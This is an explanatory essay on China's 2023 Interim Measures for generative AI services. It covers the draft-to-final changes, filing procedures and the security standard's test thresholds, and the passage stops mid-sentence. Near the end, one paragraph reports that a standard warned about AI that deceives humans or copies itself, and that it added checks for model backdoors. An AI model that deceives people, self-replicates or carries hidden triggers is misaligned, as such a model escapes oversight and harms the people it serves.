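# Zhu Yue on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

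## Zhu Yue's writings and the place of the Interim Measures in Chinese law

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's rules for companies whose publicly available AI systems produce text, images, audio or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), providers of these services must use lawful training data, protect intellectual property and personal information, and deal with prohibited content. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also go through a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. The rules don't cover AI that a company or university keeps for internal use or research.

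Zhu Yue (朱悦), who publishes in English as Yue Zhu, is an assistant professor at the Tongji University School of Law in Shanghai and a research fellow at a Shanghai centre for the social governance of AI. Internet Policy Review's author page *Yue Zhu* lists his field as cyber and information law. Two of his texts are relevant to the Measures, though neither is mainly about them.

The earlier one is a joint paper from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, in which Wang, Zhu and colleagues survey the country's AI rules and ask what a general AI law might look like. The "Zhu" in that short citation is Lingfeng Zhu, who works on data protection at the company Dreamsmart Group. Yue Zhu is listed last of the five, as corresponding author. All five say they contributed equally and do not say who wrote which part, so the paper's opinions belong to the group and not to Yue Zhu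 alone. Most of the paper deals with self-driving cars, finance, technical standards and two scholars' drafts of a future AI law, with only a few sentences on the Measures in a passage on the CAC. It does not discuss the version of the Measures that the CAC released for public comment on 11 April 2023 (the April draft), or how the final text differed from it.

The later text is a Policy Forum, a short policy article, in the journal *Science*. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), it appeared on 10 October 2025 with Zhu as first and co-corresponding author. It again covers the whole Chinese system, which the researchers divide into six pillars. It discusses the Measures mainly in relation to the filing exemptions for open-source releases and pure research.

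A limited search of Chinese-language sources found no signed commentary or press quotations by Zhu from April to August 2023, the months in which the Measures took their final shape, though some may exist. The evidence for his views therefore comes from the joint paper and the *Science* article, which was also co-written. The earlier of the two came out about seventeen months after the Measures took effect, so he was writing with hindsight about rules that the CAC was already applying. Neither text gives his reaction to the April draft. Other Chinese academics did react at the time. China Policy's 2023 roundup of expert opinion, *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, names legal scholars at Tianjin, Nankai and Peking universities but not Zhu, so their complaints are not evidence of his views.

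### Four tiers of rules

Zhu and his co-authors begin with the ranking of Chinese rules, because a reader who looks only for "the AI law" will not find one. They set out four tiers, in descending order of authority:

- laws (法律), which come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee;
- administrative regulations (行政法规), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues;
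- departmental regulations (部门规章), which ministries and agencies make, and on the same tier local regulations (地方性法规);
- normative documents (规范性文件), such as notices, guidelines and opinions, which fill in what the higher rules leave vague.

The Measures are a departmental regulation and so belong to the third tier. The legislature never voted on them. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), opens with an order recording that a CAC executive meeting approved them on 23 May 2023 and that six other bodies agreed: the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The heads of all seven signed. Article 1 names the higher rules the Measures are based on, among them the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, the Personal Information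 Protection Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The CAC was adding detail to existing statutes, and none of these four is about AI.

Compliance with the Measures is mandatory, though the word "interim" in the title can suggest otherwise. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* lists them as binding, and Zhu and his co-authors put them on the same tier as the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) classes those earlier rules as a formal and stable departmental regulation, and the Measures as a transitional, exploratory one. That fairly describes how the agencies presented the Measures, but it concerns how long the text is likely to last.

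The Interim Measures are a third-tier rule, but they matter more than that rank suggests because the upper tiers contain so little on AI. When Zhu and his co-authors wrote, China had no dedicated AI law. General statutes applied, such as criminal law in cases of fraud committed with AI, and legislators had begun to put AI clauses into bills on other subjects, including finance, road traffic and academic degrees. (The degrees bill raised the question of whether a student who has an AI write a dissertation breaches academic integrity.) The State Council had not issued any administrative regulation specifically on AI either, though two of its regulations overlapped with the subject. One, on network data security, has been in force since January 2025, and the other, on protecting minors online, has been in force since January 2024 and includes an article on addictive algorithms. On the third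 tier, Shanghai and several provinces had started to pass AI rules, but Zhu and his co-authors found that these mostly repeat existing provisions and promote local industry. The CAC's departmental regulations were therefore the highest-ranking national rules in China written specifically for AI.

A provider therefore has to read rules at several levels of the legal hierarchy, because no single document lists all of its duties. If a company wants to launch a chatbot for teenagers, for example, the Measures cover the service itself. The Personal Information Protection Law governs what the company does with its users' data, the regulation on minors bears on addictive features, and the criminal law applies if the company knowingly helps a fraudster.

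The State Council put a general law on AI on its drafting agenda in 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that it had still not passed. Scholars continue to propose drafts. The first that Zhu and his co-authors describe, the Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, came out on 15 August 2023, the day the Measures took effect. Four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published another in October 2026, as Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reported.

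### What a technical standard can do

Zhu and his co-authors treat technical standards as a large part of how the rules work in practice, although standards are not one of the four tiers. A technical standard specifies in detail how to do something, such as how to test a dataset or where to put a label on a generated image. Some Chinese standards are mandatory for everyone they cover, while others are only recommended, so a company may ignore them without breaking the law.

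The authors argue that following a recommended standard can still have legal benefits. It can create a presumption of compliance, so that an authority or court assumes a company that met the standard also met the underlying legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. It can also serve as favourable evidence in a dispute. This matters for rules as general as the Measures. A duty to use training data of good quality, for example, does not specify how many samples an engineer should check or what share of bad ones is too many. A standard can set those numbers. A provider that meets them can show the regulator that it did, while one that takes a different approach may be just as compliant but has to prove it from scratch.

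Zhu and his co-authors compare this to the harmonised standards of the European Union's AI Act. The comparison is useful, but the Chinese protection is probably less firm. The AI Act itself grants the presumption, whereas Zhu and his co-authors write only that recommended standards in China "can offer legal benefits", and they cite no statute or judgment at that point. A provider would do better to treat a Chinese standard as strong protection than as a guarantee.

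A search of the national standards platform for the Chinese term for artificial intelligence showed that 11 national, 11 industry and 13 local standards had been published by October 2024, with 36 more in preparation. The published and planned standards for generative AI covered topics including training datasets, labelling and cybersecurity. Only one mandatory standard had reached the proposal stage, so nearly all the technical detail was in formally voluntary documents.

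### The two regulations that came before

The Measures were the CAC's third regulation on algorithms and AI in under two years. In 2023, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the three the country's "most concrete and impactful" rules in the field. The dates and issuing bodies below are from *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*.

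| Regulation | In force since | Issuing bodies | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | CAC, two ministries, market regulator | Software that selects or ranks what users see |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | CAC, two ministries | Synthetic text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | CAC, six other bodies | Generative AI services for the public |

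The rules on recommendation algorithms answered a worry about news and video apps. By the late 2010s platforms were using machine learning to decide what each person saw, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes the resulting concern over echo chambers, over users' lack of control and, above all, over the power to manipulate public opinion. The CAC responded by making providers file their algorithms if these could sway opinion or mobilise people. It issued the rules on 31 December 2021. (A footnote in the joint paper has 26 November 2022, apparently the date of a government web page.)

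"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter media. The rules mainly targeted deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos and voices of real people, but they also mentioned text. Read literally, they already covered chatbots when they came into force, only three months before the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI.

The CAC moved quickly because of ChatGPT, whose arrival in late 2022 set off a rush in China to build domestic rivals, as Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Sheehan gave the clearest explanation of this haste in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert comments on the April draft. He noted that the draft covered almost the same uses as the deep synthesis rules, with "code" replacing "virtual scenes".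 But the CAC had written those earlier rules with sound and pictures in mind, and had not anticipated tens of millions of people typing questions to a chatbot. In the same collection, Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out that blocking keywords works on a search engine but fails on a model that composes a new answer each time, so the regulator had to address how companies build the model. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, thought the main novelty was the demands on training data, which the deep synthesis rules had barely touched.

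According to China Policy, Wang Ran of Tianjin University Law School doubted that the draft was needed because it was so similar to the existing rules. Wang had a point about the overlap in scope, but the comments by Triolo and Toner suggest that the new text did something the old rules could not, since a ban on undeclared deepfakes gives a regulator little control over what goes into a language model.

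In his comment for DigiChina, Sheehan observed more broadly that the CAC writes a separate regulation for each application of AI, while the EU wrote one act for most of them. The CAC's approach makes for precise rules, but each new product can require the regulator to draft new ones. The CAC could move so fast in 2023 because it could reuse its tools, chiefly algorithm filing, which the recommendation rules had created and the deep synthesis rules had already used.

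The pattern has continued since the joint paper appeared. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and Legal 500 now lists separate rules for AI ethics and human-like AI services. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that a government safety framework mentions AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, but that no regulation covers them yet. Having so many separate texts makes compliance harder for companies. People Caixin interviewed about the Zhejiang draft said it was meant to address firms' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

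Zhu and his co-authors read the Interim Measures as one part of this fragmented body of rules, which makes sense only when all four tiers and the technical standards are read together. They see the Algorithm Registry as central to the CAC's approach. This is their name for the filing system in which providers of certain recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services must register before offering them in China.

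## From the April 2023 draft to the final text: scope, provider duties and training data

The Measures govern how a company trains its model, long before it registers the product, and how it handles the model's output and users' data after launch. The CAC rewrote most of these clauses between the April draft, which had 21 articles, and the final text, which has 24. It took comments on the draft until 10 May 2023. Even the state-owned China Daily (2023) warned that the AI industry was "likely to bear heavy transaction and social costs".

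### Who the rules cover

In the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, Article 2 applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and to services for the public. Under this wording, a university laboratory that never released anything would have to comply. Toner, commenting in the DigiChina collection, found this odd because the remaining articles placed duties on providers of products and services, which seemed to leave researchers out. She wondered whether a later draft would resolve the contradiction.

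Part of the contradiction comes from the translation. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that under the Chinese text the rules apply only to someone who develops or uses a generative AI product and, in doing so, serves the public. The original has no "and" before the words about serving the public, which supports their reading. The draft therefore probably did not regulate pure research, though a lawyer could hardly have guaranteed this to a laboratory in April 2023.

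The final Article 2 drops "research and develop" from the sentence on coverage and exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, treat this as a real narrowing that followed the consultation. If Sun and Zeng are right about the draft, the change was closer to a clarification. Either way, it mattered to businesses. Duan, Cai and Jin of the law firm Han Kun, in *平衡与发展* (2023), expected it to ease the worries of many companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work.

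The final text still does not define "the public". Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling had asked in the DigiChina collection whether the term meant only consumers, which would leave out services sold to businesses. The final text resolves this for businesses that use AI internally, but is less clear about the companies that sell them the AI. In a second article, *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng point to an expert opinion on the CAC's official WeChat account that supports both internal use and supply between such organisations. The opinion is a good indication of the regulator's attitude but does not bind it.

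Zhu's only point that bears on these changes is that purely academic use and open-source releases are exempt from filing, which Xinhua reported from the *Science* article. The academic exemption follows directly from Article 2. The Measures do not mention open-source releases, so that exemption depends on the view that posting a model for download is not a service to the public.

The final text adds a way to enforce the rules against foreign services. Under Article 20, if one breaks the rules, the CAC tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. Duan, Cai and Jin write that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product has to comply with the Measures itself.

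### Training data and annotation

Article 7 of the draft made providers responsible for the lawful origin of the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and in "optimization training", which later adjusts the model. It also required them to be able to ensure that the data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final Article 7 instead requires providers to take "effective measures" to improve these four qualities.

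If a model is trained on text scraped from the web, one false page in a billion would breach the draft's guarantee of truth. Under the final text's duty to take effective measures, a company can comply by filtering its data well, even if some false pages get through. Sun and Zeng call this a move from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations.

It answered the objection that foreign and Chinese critics shared. Toner thought the guarantee might push Chinese teams to build better filters, but expected them mostly to struggle to assemble the enormous datasets they needed to keep up with foreign competitors. Kawashima, a law professor at Kobe University, records similar complaints from inside China in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025). At a Renmin University conference about two weeks after the draft appeared, Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, said that requiring accurate output conflicted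 with how generative AI works, and that regulators should at first focus on illegal uses. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, objected to requiring all training data and output to be true.

Cheng's comment is more telling because Cheng's ministry later co-signed the Measures. Kawashima infers that other parts of the government pushed back against a draft the CAC had issued alone. He also notes that on 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to general-purpose AI, an environment for innovation and risk prevention. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the timing, since the CAC approved the new text less than four weeks after that meeting.

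A February 2024 technical document, which Kawashima treats as the working guide to the Measures, narrowed the discretion over data quality that the softer wording had left to companies. It requires providers to check a data source before and after collecting from it, and bars them from using the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy" information. They must also filter all their data by keyword. An engineer can meet a 5% threshold but could never have guaranteed that the data was true. However, the threshold only measures content the authorities object to, so a dataset full of harmless factual errors could pass.

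Other parts of Article 7 changed less. Data must still come from lawful sources, and using personal information still requires the person's consent or another legal basis. The draft had banned data "containing" content that infringes intellectual property rights, while the final text tells providers not to infringe rights that others lawfully hold. The rule now concerns the provider's conduct more than the dataset's contents. It still doesn't settle whether copying protected works to train a model is infringement, although Toner had called the draft clause opaque because the copyright status of scraped data was unclear.

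Unlike the draft, the final text requires lawful sources for "foundation models" (the large general models on which companies build their own products) as well as for data. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) suggests that a model already in the CAC's deep synthesis filings can count as legitimate, but finds the status of models trained abroad, such as Meta's openly released LLaMA, unclear. Sun and Zeng had already warned that users of open-source models would have trouble complying with the draft, since developers often release these models without full details of the training data and later contributors modify them.

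Article 8 covers data annotation, which means labeling training examples, for instance by marking what a picture shows or which of two answers is better. The draft and the final text both require clear and workable annotation rules, training for annotators and spot checks of their work. The final text also requires providers to assess annotation quality, supervise annotators and raise their awareness of the law.

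The draft also applied to "human annotation" (人工标注), whereas the Cyberspace Administration of China's final text refers only to "data annotation" (数据标注). The English version in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) still has "manual tagging", so its readers will miss the change. Under the Chinese wording, a provider that uses one model to label data for another appears to have the same duties as one that uses human annotators.

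### Responsibility for what the model produces

Article 5 of the draft held providers responsible as the "producer" of everything their product generated. Providers included companies that offer a model through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Toner, who disclosed that she sat on OpenAI's board, called this appealingly simple but impractical, because a developer would be responsible for faults caused by a client's app design or by the client's failure to restrict its users.

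The final text did not resolve this objection. Article 9 still makes providers responsible as content producers, and the definition in Article 22 still includes services offered through APIs. The CAC did replace the draft's undefined label with "producers of online information content", a term from its 2019 rules on internet content. Sun and Zeng consider this somewhat clearer but a poor fit, because those rules were meant for people who write or publish something, while a chatbot answers whatever its user types. Article 9 also requires providers to sign a service agreement with registered users. The agreement can divide rights and duties between them, but Sun and Zeng think it cannot shift all of the provider's liability to the user.

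Zou and Zhang point out that providers now carry both a producer's responsibility for content and a platform's responsibility for policing it, which earlier Chinese rules had kept separate. Some Chinese scholars find the combination too heavy a burden. Zou and Zhang defend it, arguing that a provider's training choices shape every answer. Their argument is persuasive for a company that trains and runs its own chatbot, but much weaker for one that rents a model and has little influence over its training. Zou and Zhang also report calls for finer distinctions between the actors.

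Critics got most of what they asked for on accuracy. Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, writing for DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns and cannot tell truth from falsehood, and that the draft did not define truth. Matt Sheehan observed that the requirement made no sense for images. The final Article 4 calls for effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. Kawashima concludes that it allows some hallucination, the confident invention of facts, whereas a strict reading of the draft allowed none. The list of forbidden content also became more predictable. The draft banned anything that might upset the economic or social order, while the final text refers to content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit.

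The final text also dropped the deadline for retraining. Under Article 15 of the draft, when a provider found non-compliant output or a user reported it, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, prevent it from recurring by retraining the model or similar means. Read together with Article 4, this covered ordinary factual errors. The final Article 14 applies to illegal content. The provider must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as retraining, and report to the authorities, which the draft article did not require. Sun and Zeng describe the new duty as merely one to stop, remove and report. This understates it, since the text still includes retraining.

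The final text gave companies the most new freedom in handling user data. Article 11 of the draft prohibited companies from profiling users based on what they typed and from passing their inputs to others, unless other laws provided otherwise. The final article does not ban profiling and prohibits only "illegal" sharing, though it adds a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information. Duan, Cai and Jin consider this closer to the Personal Information Protection Law, which relies on consent and necessity, and think it leaves more scope to improve models with users' conversations. That law still limits profiling, however.

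Under the final text, users can ask to see, copy, correct, supplement or delete their personal information, a longer list of rights than in the draft. Caroline Meinhardt had wondered in the DigiChina collection how a company could carry out such requests once the information was in its training data. Neither the draft nor the final text explains this.

Several other duties changed too:

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures |
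|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Art. 13: a system for handling users' complaints | Art. 15: an easy-to-use channel open to the public, with published procedures and response times |
| Misuse by users | Art. 19: suspend or end service for breaches of law, business ethics or social morality | Art. 14: act against illegal activity, with steps from a warning to termination; keep records and report it |
| Overuse | Art. 10: prevent excessive reliance or addiction among all users | Art. 10: prevent it among minors |
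| Real names | Art. 9: require users' real identities | No separate clause |
| Details of training data | Art. 17: provide information that could affect users' trust or choices, as regulators require | Art. 19: explain sources, scale and types to inspectors |

The real-name change has less effect than it appears to because, as Kawashima notes, the Cybersecurity Law still requires identity checks wherever it applies. The final text is stricter than the draft on complaints, although it lets each provider set its own response times.

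### A bank and its chatbot

A hypothetical case shows how the two texts divide duties. A developer in Hangzhou trains a language model. A bank first uses the model through an API to summarise loan files for its staff, and a year later adds it to the bank's mobile app to answer customers' questions.

The final Measures do not apply while the developer is only training the model. Under the draft, the developer would have had to rely on Sun and Zeng's reading of Article 2 to argue that it was exempt. With either text, general law still applies, so the developer needs a legal basis for any personal information in its training data.

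Once the bank's staff start using the model, the final text clearly exempts the bank, because it is an enterprise that applies the technology without serving the public. The draft had no such exemption and left the meaning of "the public" open. The developer's position is less certain. Under the draft, if a single corporate client counted as the public, the developer's API made it a provider and therefore the producer of every summary. Under the final text, the developer has a good argument that it doesn't serve the public either, as long as it supplies only the bank and similar organisations for internal use. If anyone can sign up for the same API, the developer has a provider's duties for that open service, regardless of how the bank uses its own access.

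Once the bank opens the chatbot to customers, it becomes a provider under both texts. The final Measures require it to sign service agreements with registered users, protect what they type, run a complaints channel and deal with illegal output. It may also need to complete an assessment and filing. If a customer reported that the chatbot had quoted the wrong mortgage rate, the draft would have given the bank three months to prevent a repeat by retraining a model it doesn't control, or by similar means. Under the final text, a wrong rate is not in itself illegal content, but the bank has to show that it takes effective measures to keep answers accurate. It may separately be liable to the customer under ordinary civil law.

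If the chatbot produces defamatory content, the bank must stop the output, remove it and report it, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model. The developer is probably now a provider too, because the definition includes services offered through an API and its model reaches the public through the bank's app. In that case, Article 7 applies to its training data, including data it collected before the Measures covered the developer. A developer that hopes to sell to the public one day therefore has good reason to follow Article 7 from the start, even while it is exempt.

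Neither the draft nor the final text divides responsibility between the bank and the developer whose model it uses, so the two companies will have to do it by contract. The bank will want a warranty that the model and its data have lawful sources, and a promise that the developer will fix illegal output quickly. The developer will want limits on how the bank uses the model. The contract determines who pays whom, but the regulator can still hold either company to its own duties as a provider.

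## Security assessment, algorithm filing and content labels

The bank and its developer can divide liability by contract, but they also have to deal with the regulator. Article 17 of the Measures imposes two duties on a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The provider must carry out a security assessment under the relevant national rules. It must also file its algorithm under the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, and update or cancel the filing when circumstances change. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023) of the law firm Han Kun call these duties the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

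### Which services Article 17 covers

Article 6 of the April draft, the matching clause, had no such condition of its own. On its face, anyone had to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a generative AI product to the public, and also had to file the algorithm. The final text limits both duties to services that can sway opinion or mobilise people, and drops the word "before". On paper, the maker of an app that only removes backgrounds from photos now has a good argument that neither duty applies.

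The narrowing has probably made little difference to chatbots. The CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments apply the same phrase to forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and information sharing, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can move people to take a particular action. Qi, in *AI in Chains*, a commentary from late 2023, expected the authorities to read the condition so broadly that nearly every provider serving the public would have to file.

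Later practice is consistent with this. In July 2026 Beijing's internet regulator announced, in *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), that seven AI services running on phones had completed filing, among them Apple Intelligence. A phone's built-in AI features are very different from a discussion forum. Guangzhou interprets even the older filing duty broadly. In its guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the city tells every business that uses recommendation algorithms in an online service to file, although the article quoted beside that advice covers only services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. A cautious bank would file even though its lawyers could argue that a mortgage chatbot does not mobilise anyone.

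### Two filings and a registration

Algorithm filing is the older procedure. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a signed undertaking, a description of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text the company proposes to make public. The company also enters the type of algorithm and its field of use in the online form. Under the 2022 regulation, the authorities have 30 working days to accept a complete application, issue a number and publish the entry.

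The other procedure is the filing of generative AI services, often called large-model filing (大模型备案). Article 17 does not mention it; the CAC developed it while applying the Measures. The security assessment is part of this filing. A provider applies to the internet regulator of its province, which passes the application up to the CAC. Under the February 2024 technical document that set the 5% limit on bad training data, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), providers are to carry out the assessment themselves when they file and submit the report. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service and its number to a public list.

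Companies that build on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration (登记). If an app calls such a model through an API, the app's provider registers with the local regulator instead of filing a model with the CAC. In the hypothetical case, the Hangzhou developer would file its model through Zhejiang province, and the bank would register its chatbot where the bank is based. If the developer hasn't completed its filing, the bank can't register. It would have to wait, switch to a filed model or attempt a full filing for a model it didn't build. Registration doesn't remove the separate duty to file algorithms under Article 17.

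After launch, the bank must show customers which filed or registered service its chatbot uses. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires the model's name and its filing or launch number to appear in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China closed the old algorithm filing system and opened a single website where companies file for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. The change did not merge the legal duties.

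### Before launch or after it?

Zhu and his co-authors see the Algorithm Registry as central. They write that providers must register "before offering services in China", citing the CAC's three regulations.

The 2022 regulation sets a different deadline. Its Article 24, which the Guangzhou guide quotes, requires a provider to file within ten working days from the day it starts the service, so a company may launch before filing. The same deadline applies to generative AI providers because Article 17 of the Measures refers them to that regulation for algorithm filing. The sentence in the joint paper therefore misstates the legal texts.

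It describes what happens to a chatbot much more accurately. The Guangzhou guide describes large-model filing as a filing for going online. In *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), the Beijing regulator states more explicitly that registration is how the authorities *allow* an app to go online and provide its service. By 19 November 2026, they had cleared another 106 apps in the city. In effect, this is a licence, which the ten-day rule does not indicate.

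App stores had begun to ask for permits even earlier. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told the developers that they lacked the permits required to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules. A ten-day period after launch is of little help to a company whose app store requires the paperwork before launch.

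The joint paper treats two separate filings as one. The law allows companies to make the older filing, for algorithms, after launch, but in practice they make the newer one, for generative AI services, before launch. The paper's advice is sound for a company planning a public chatbot, but a video platform that has changed its recommendation software has more time to file than the paper suggests.

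### What the counts measure

The same merging affects the paper's main statistic. Zhu and his co-authors write that "over 2579 deep synthesis algorithms and generative AIs" had been registered by August 2024. Their footnote, which relies on a WeChat post by Xiaowei Guo, lists 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms, 446 information service algorithms, 188 generative AI services (about 7% of the total) and 26 local entries. The information service category covers software such as recommendation and ranking systems, so its 446 entries do not fit the paper's description of the total.

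The figure of 2,579 also probably isn't the size of any one register. It adds algorithm filings to generative AI filings, and a single chatbot may need both, so the total can count one product twice. The total shows how widely the CAC had used filing within two and a half years of the first regulation, but the number of chatbots it had cleared was 188.

That number has since grown more than sixfold. By 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and local regulators had registered 955 apps or functions. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the official totals for the end of 2025 as 748 and 435. The CAC accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, with 520 in those ten months compared with 330 the year before,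 so more companies are building on models that others have filed. The notice gives no total for algorithm filings, so it can't be used to update the 2,579 figure.

The category now covers a wide range of services. The 133 newest entries, which completed filing in September and October 2026, include three services that run on phones and one that simulates human companionship.

### The security standard

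Article 17 requires a security assessment without describing one. For the first half-year after the Measures took effect, providers had only a draft of the technical document to go by. The national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the final version on 29 February 2024. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, stresses that the document was not mandatory, but calls it the first time a national body had set out what an assessment of algorithm security should examine and by what criteria. (The document lists a Jia Kai among its drafters.)

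A national standard with almost the same title, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft it. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, a type to which Zhu and his co-authors ascribe legal advantages. The introduction describes the standard as supporting the filing process, which gives applicants a strong reason to follow it.

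The word for "security" in these titles, 安全, also means "safety". The Georgetown research centre CSET chose "safety" for its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. Most of the standard is about content. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", from subversion to pornography; nine kinds of discrimination; five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property; seven violations of other people's rights; and two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The last group covers the bank's chatbot, and the standard requires safeguards that match the risk.

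The tests have the same numerical limits in the 2024 document and the 2025 standard:

| What the provider tests | Minimum size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
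| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

A provider also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords. It updates this list every week and renews the question banks every month. The bank of 2,000 questions must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each kind of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 for each of the others.

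To pass these tests, the Hangzhou developer's staff must read 4,000 pieces of training data and find problems in no more than 160. They must also put 1,000 test questions to the model, and up to 100 answers may contain forbidden content. The limit on answers applies before any filtering, so it is less lax than it sounds for a rule about subversion. The developer can still block many of the bad answers with keywords or with a classifier, a second model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable.

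The last test in the table guards against chatbots that pass the others the easiest way, by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The bank of questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refuses 16 of 300 of these questions fails. The test counts only refusals, so a model can pass with bland or one-sided answers.

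A bigger weakness is that the provider writes the questions. The minimum numbers control how many questions cover each risk but not how hard they are, so a 95% refusal rate means little if the question bank contains only crude provocations. The thresholds give engineers a useful target, but they are poor evidence for comparing the safety of two companies' models.

The 2025 standard is in some ways looser than the 2024 document it is based on. It keeps only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers in its main text, and moves the other figures to an annex of reference methods. The 2024 document told providers to suspend users who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the standard lets each provider set and publish its own limit. The standard also drops the requirement that the company's legal representative, the head of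 the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part all sign the assessment report.

The 2025 standard also omits a requirement that affects foreign and open-source models. In 2024, a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model had to choose one that had completed filing. A company can now adapt an unfiled model without breaching the standard on that point, but it still can't use the quick registration route, which is open only to apps that call filed models.

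TC260 also dropped a passage on long-term dangers. The 2024 document urged providers to be careful with AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The passage included no tests for these risks, so removing it changes little in practice. The newer text adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on phones. Those models need a safety module that screens output, keeps logs and updates its keywords whenever the device is online.

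### Visible and hidden labels

Both versions of the security document require generated images and video to be labeled in line with national rules. Those rules start with Article 12 of the Measures, which requires providers to label images, video and other generated content in line with the deep synthesis regulation. Under that regulation, providers must add a technical mark to everything their service generates or edits, without interfering with its use. They must also add a conspicuous label when the content could confuse or mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that imitates a human writer.

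Neither text explained in much detail what a label should look like or what happens to it when someone reposts the file. The CAC published draft labelling rules in September 2024 and was still consulting on them when Zhu and his co-authors wrote their paper, which mentions the draft in one sentence. The final version, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, came out in March 2025, two months after the paper, and took effect on 1 September. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026), a law professor in Beijing, describes the labelling measures as building on the 2022 deep synthesis rules, which set up the labelling regime. Zhang presents this as typical of how Chinese AI rules develop, with each regulation extending an earlier one.

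A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect the same day, specifies how to make the labels. It is probably the one mandatory standard that Zhu and his co-authors had seen at the proposal stage.

The labelling rules distinguish two kinds of content label:

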